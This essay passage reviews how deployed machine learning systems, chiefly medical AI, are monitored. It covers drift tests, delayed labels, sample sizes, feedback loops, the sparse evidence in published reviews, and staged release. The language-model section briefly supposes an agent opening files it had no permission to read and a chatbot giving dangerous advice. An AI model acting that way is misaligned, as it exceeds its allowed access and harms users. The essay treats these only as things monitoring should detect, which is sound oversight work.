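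Whether a safeguard counts as validation is debatable. Myllyaho and colleagues argue that it does, because it helps to ensure that the system works as intended in situations its developers never saw, though they accept that the idea has no established definition. Their argument suits a failure monitor, which produces evidence about how well the system is working. It suits a safety channel less well, because stopping the car does not show that the car meets anybody's needs. The backup is also part of the system, so it needs validating too, for example by stalling the camera on purpose. Its log can still provide evidence. If the backup took over 3 times in January and 40 times in June, something has probably gone wrong, even if the car has not hit anyone.

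### Watching inputs and outputs

A team can check a model's inputs as soon as they arrive. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, list dozens of ways to detect data drift. The most common named measure, which appears in 19 studies, is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

D = the largest value of |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

F₁(x) is the share of the original cases with a value of at most x, and F₂(x) is the share of recent ones. If 60 per cent of the patients in the original tests were 65 or younger, but only 45 per cent of this month's are, the gap at that age is 0.15. D is the largest gap at any age.

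With enough data, this test detects changes too small to matter. For two groups of 10,000 patients, a gap of 0.02 is statistically significant. The test also misses concept drift when the inputs stay the same. In the earlier example, the patients' readings would look the same before and after the new treatment.

Outputs are just as easy to collect. If a sepsis model that used to flag 18 per cent of hospital stays begins to flag 30 per cent, either the patients or the model's behaviour has changed. A steady rate is less informative, because a rise in missed cases can offset a rise in false alarms.

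*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin and colleagues, 2025) proposes separate statistical tests for a change in the data and a loss of performance. A change in the data is a reason to investigate, but it does not show that the model has got worse. One study in the review by El Arab and colleagues found clinically meaningful drift with no obvious fall in overall performance.

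### Labels that arrive late or never

To measure performance directly, a team needs labels, the correct answers to individual cases. It can take a month to check a prediction that a patient will die within 30 days, and five years to check a prediction that cancer will return within five years. Some labels are never available. For example, a bank that rejects a loan applicant does not find out whether that person would have repaid the loan.

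Even when labels arrive promptly, a team may need a long time to collect enough of them. Suppose a model had an error rate of 5 per cent when its developers tested it, and the team wants to notice if the rate rises to 8 per cent. They accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise (its power). With p₀ for the old rate and p₁ for the new one, the number of labelled cases they need is approximately:

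n = (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5 and 80 per cent. The answer is 383 cases, of which a model with the old error rate would get about 19 wrong. The team raises the alarm at 27 errors. If experts label 20 cases a week, labelling all 383 takes just over 19 weeks.

| Error rate rises from 5% to | Labelled cases needed | Weeks at 20 cases a week |
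|---|---|---|
| 6% | 3,118 | 156 |
| 8% | 383 | 19 |
| 10% | 150 | 8 |
| 15% | 44 | 2 |

If the system handles 200 cases a week in total, a rise to 8 per cent will cause about 115 extra errors in those 19 weeks. If each label takes a month to arrive, the alarm will come a month later. Checking a single group of patients takes longer, because a group that makes up a tenth of the labelled cases would need 191 weeks, or nearly four years, to supply 383 labelled cases.

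Checking more often isn't enough by itself, because each check can raise a false alarm. A team that tests each week's cases separately, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each time, has a 93 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The team can instead keep a running total of errors above the expected number and raise the alarm when the total passes a limit set to keep false alarms rare over the whole year.

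The labelled cases must also be a fair sample. If doctors check only the patients a model flags, the team will learn about false alarms but not about missed cases. One hospital service in the review by El Arab and colleagues looked for misses by having consultants read cases a second time and tracking patients who came back.

A model can seem to become less accurate when doctors act successfully on its predictions. Suppose a model correctly gives 1,000 patients a 30 per cent risk of a complication. Doctors treat them all, which prevents half of the 300 expected complications. The recorded rate is then 15 per cent, so the model appears to overestimate the risk twofold. If the team retrains it on this data, the new model may give similar patients a risk of 15 per cent. Doctors who treat only above 20 per cent will stop treating them, and the complication rate will return to 30 per cent. El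 Arab and colleagues describe a study that found this kind of feedback and showed that monitoring that accounts for it can prevent harmful retraining.

When labels are missing, some teams track a model's confidence or run a second model and count disagreements. Nearly half of the studies in the review by Naveed and colleagues describe monitoring without labels. These methods can give an early warning, but counting disagreements misses the mistakes that both models make.

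### Monitoring in use and monitoring on paper

Naveed and colleagues conducted a multivocal review, which covers grey literature such as company blogs and tool manuals as well as academic papers. Their searches returned 9,147 results. After removing duplicates and unsuitable items and adding studies found through citations, they had 136 studies from 2009 to early 2025, of which 36 were grey literature. They sorted each study by type of research.

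| Type of study | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiment, simulation or academic case study | 72 | 53% |
| Proposal with no evaluation beyond a small example | 32 | 24% |
| Evaluation in industry, including surveys of practitioners | 18 | 13% |
| Conceptual framework | 10 | 7% |
| Account of practical experience | 3 | 2% |
| Opinion | 1 | 1% |

The 18 industrial evaluations include surveys, and at least two of the 18 studies proposed no monitor, so not all of them tested a working one. Only one of the 18 came from the grey literature. Of the 36 grey literature items, 22 proposed something without evaluating it, and about two-thirds mentioned no limitations. Many describe products, so their publishers have a reason to leave limitations out.

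The studies also focus on technical measures. Forty-five aimed to detect a loss of performance, eight to ensure fairness, and three to protect privacy. Only one aimed to prevent alert fatigue, a common reason that warnings fail.

The first author extracted most of the data alone, after the other authors got closely matching results in a trial on nine papers. The reviewers read only the first 200 Google results and had to exclude websites whose terms restricted research use. Companies may monitor their systems without publishing anything about it, so actual monitoring may be much better than these counts suggest.

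Reviews of medical AI found a similar gap between advice and practice. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) included 39 sources. The team chose them from over 13,000, according to JBI, which develops methods for evidence reviews. Only nine of the 39 described a method that had been tested or used in a clinic. Three covered fairness monitoring, and one of those three described its use in practice.

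The two reviews by El Arab and colleagues searched through February 2026 and suggest that little had changed. The first combined 25 earlier reviews, which widely recommended monitoring but offered little evidence from routine care. Some of these reviews rely on the same sources, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement among 25 independent reviews would be. The second looked for original studies and found only 18 among 1,214 records. These include silent trials, robustness tests and studies of hospital management, and only a few followed a system that clinicians were using. In one of those few, staff tracked failures to send images to the right program, changed the routing rules and eventually replaced a model.

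Governance documents are more common. Of the 29 that Hussein and colleagues analysed, 17 covered monitoring and maintenance. Their common advice is to log and audit the system continuously, watch for data drift and feedback, and have a way to shut the system down after a major error. At least one framework was in use, covering 52 models at Duke University's health system.

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review, cites a national sample in which 58.1 per cent of US hospitals monitored their AI systems after introducing them in 2024. Most of the hospitals that did so had no continuous check for drift. Manufacturers seem to do little to make up for this. Dolin and colleagues cite a finding that only 9 per cent of AI health tools registered with the FDA included a plan for surveillance after deployment, though some manufacturers may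 have plans that the public records leave out.

### Language models and agents

There is even less published evidence on monitoring language models after release. Naveed and colleagues excluded these models to keep their review manageable. In their second review, El Arab and colleagues include studies of language models in radiology, but class those studies as safety tests before deployment. Mirto and colleagues' map of research on agents and similar systems contains few papers on detecting change after deployment. It contains more papers on ways to monitor a running system, but those methods are not necessarily in use.

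The methods for checking ordinary models only partly work for chatbots and agents. Because of the oracle problem, someone usually has to read a chatbot's answers to label them. Companies that build on another firm's model can rerun a fixed set of tasks every day and compare the results, which would reveal a sudden change in the model but not a change in what users ask. For an agent, the team also needs a log of every action, which could show, for example, that the agent opened files it had no permission to read.

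Rare harms are especially hard to find by sampling. Suppose a service has 10 million conversations a day, and 1 in 100,000, or 100 a day, contains dangerous advice. Staff who read 1,000 random conversations a day will find one about every 100 days. If one affected user in 50 reports the problem, the company will receive two reports a day.

Incident reports reveal rare failures quickly, but they don't measure how common those failures are. The number of reports may double because the system has become worse, twice as many people use it, or a newspaper has written about it. People also report only what they notice, and someone who obtained dangerous help on purpose won't report it. A useful report records the model version, the instructions it received and the actions it took, so that engineers can reproduce the failure.

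Medicine monitors drugs after approval, a practice called pharmacovigilance. Researchers have proposed a similar practice for medical AI, called algorithmovigilance, and the frameworks that Hussein and colleagues reviewed recommend a way for staff to report errors. El Arab and colleagues warn that the evidence behind the idea is still limited, and none of these reviews measures how well incident reporting works for language models or agents.

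### Releasing in stages

Critics can object that monitoring moves the risk of testing from developers to users. A company that expects to find faults after release may test less beforehand, and the people affected by those faults have usually not agreed to be test subjects. The worked example supports this objection, since 19 weeks passed and the model made 115 extra errors before the monitor detected the decline.

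Developers can argue for releasing a system in stages, with a rule set in advance for when to stop. The first stage can be a silent trial, in which nobody acts on the output. The review of reviews by El Arab and colleagues describes an analysis of 75 such trials, which found that models often did worse than on stored data. The trials exposed these weaknesses before any patient depended on the models. In the next stage, a person can check every answer before anyone uses it, like the consultants who read cases a second time.

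The system starts to work with less supervision only after this, and on a small number of cases. Suppose a hospital tries it on 100 patients and will stop the trial at the third serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is 5 per cent, the hospital has about an 88 per cent chance of stopping the trial. If the rate is an acceptable 1 per cent, it has about an 8 per cent chance of stopping needlessly. Releasing a system with the 5 per cent rate to 10,000 patients at once would have caused about 500 serious errors.

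The rule protects patients only if the hospital pauses at each stage until the labels arrive. If errors take 30 days to appear and the hospital continues at 100 patients a week without pausing, it will treat about 430 more people before it knows the results for the first hundred. At an error rate of 5 per cent, about 21 of them will suffer a serious error.

Staged release only partly answers the objection. The first patients still take a risk and should know about it, and 100 cases will almost certainly not reveal a harm that affects 1 person in 10,000. There is also little direct evidence that the approach works. El Arab and colleagues found no trials that tested whether a particular way of introducing or monitoring medical AI improved results for patients. The case for staged release rests mainly on the arithmetic, which is convincing for common errors that people notice quickly but weak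 for rare or hidden ones.

After an update, the system should go back to an earlier stage, and the team needs to keep the old version in case it has to restore it. This limits how often a developer can update a system. If labels take a month to arrive and a new version comes out every month, the developer will replace each version before knowing how well it worked.
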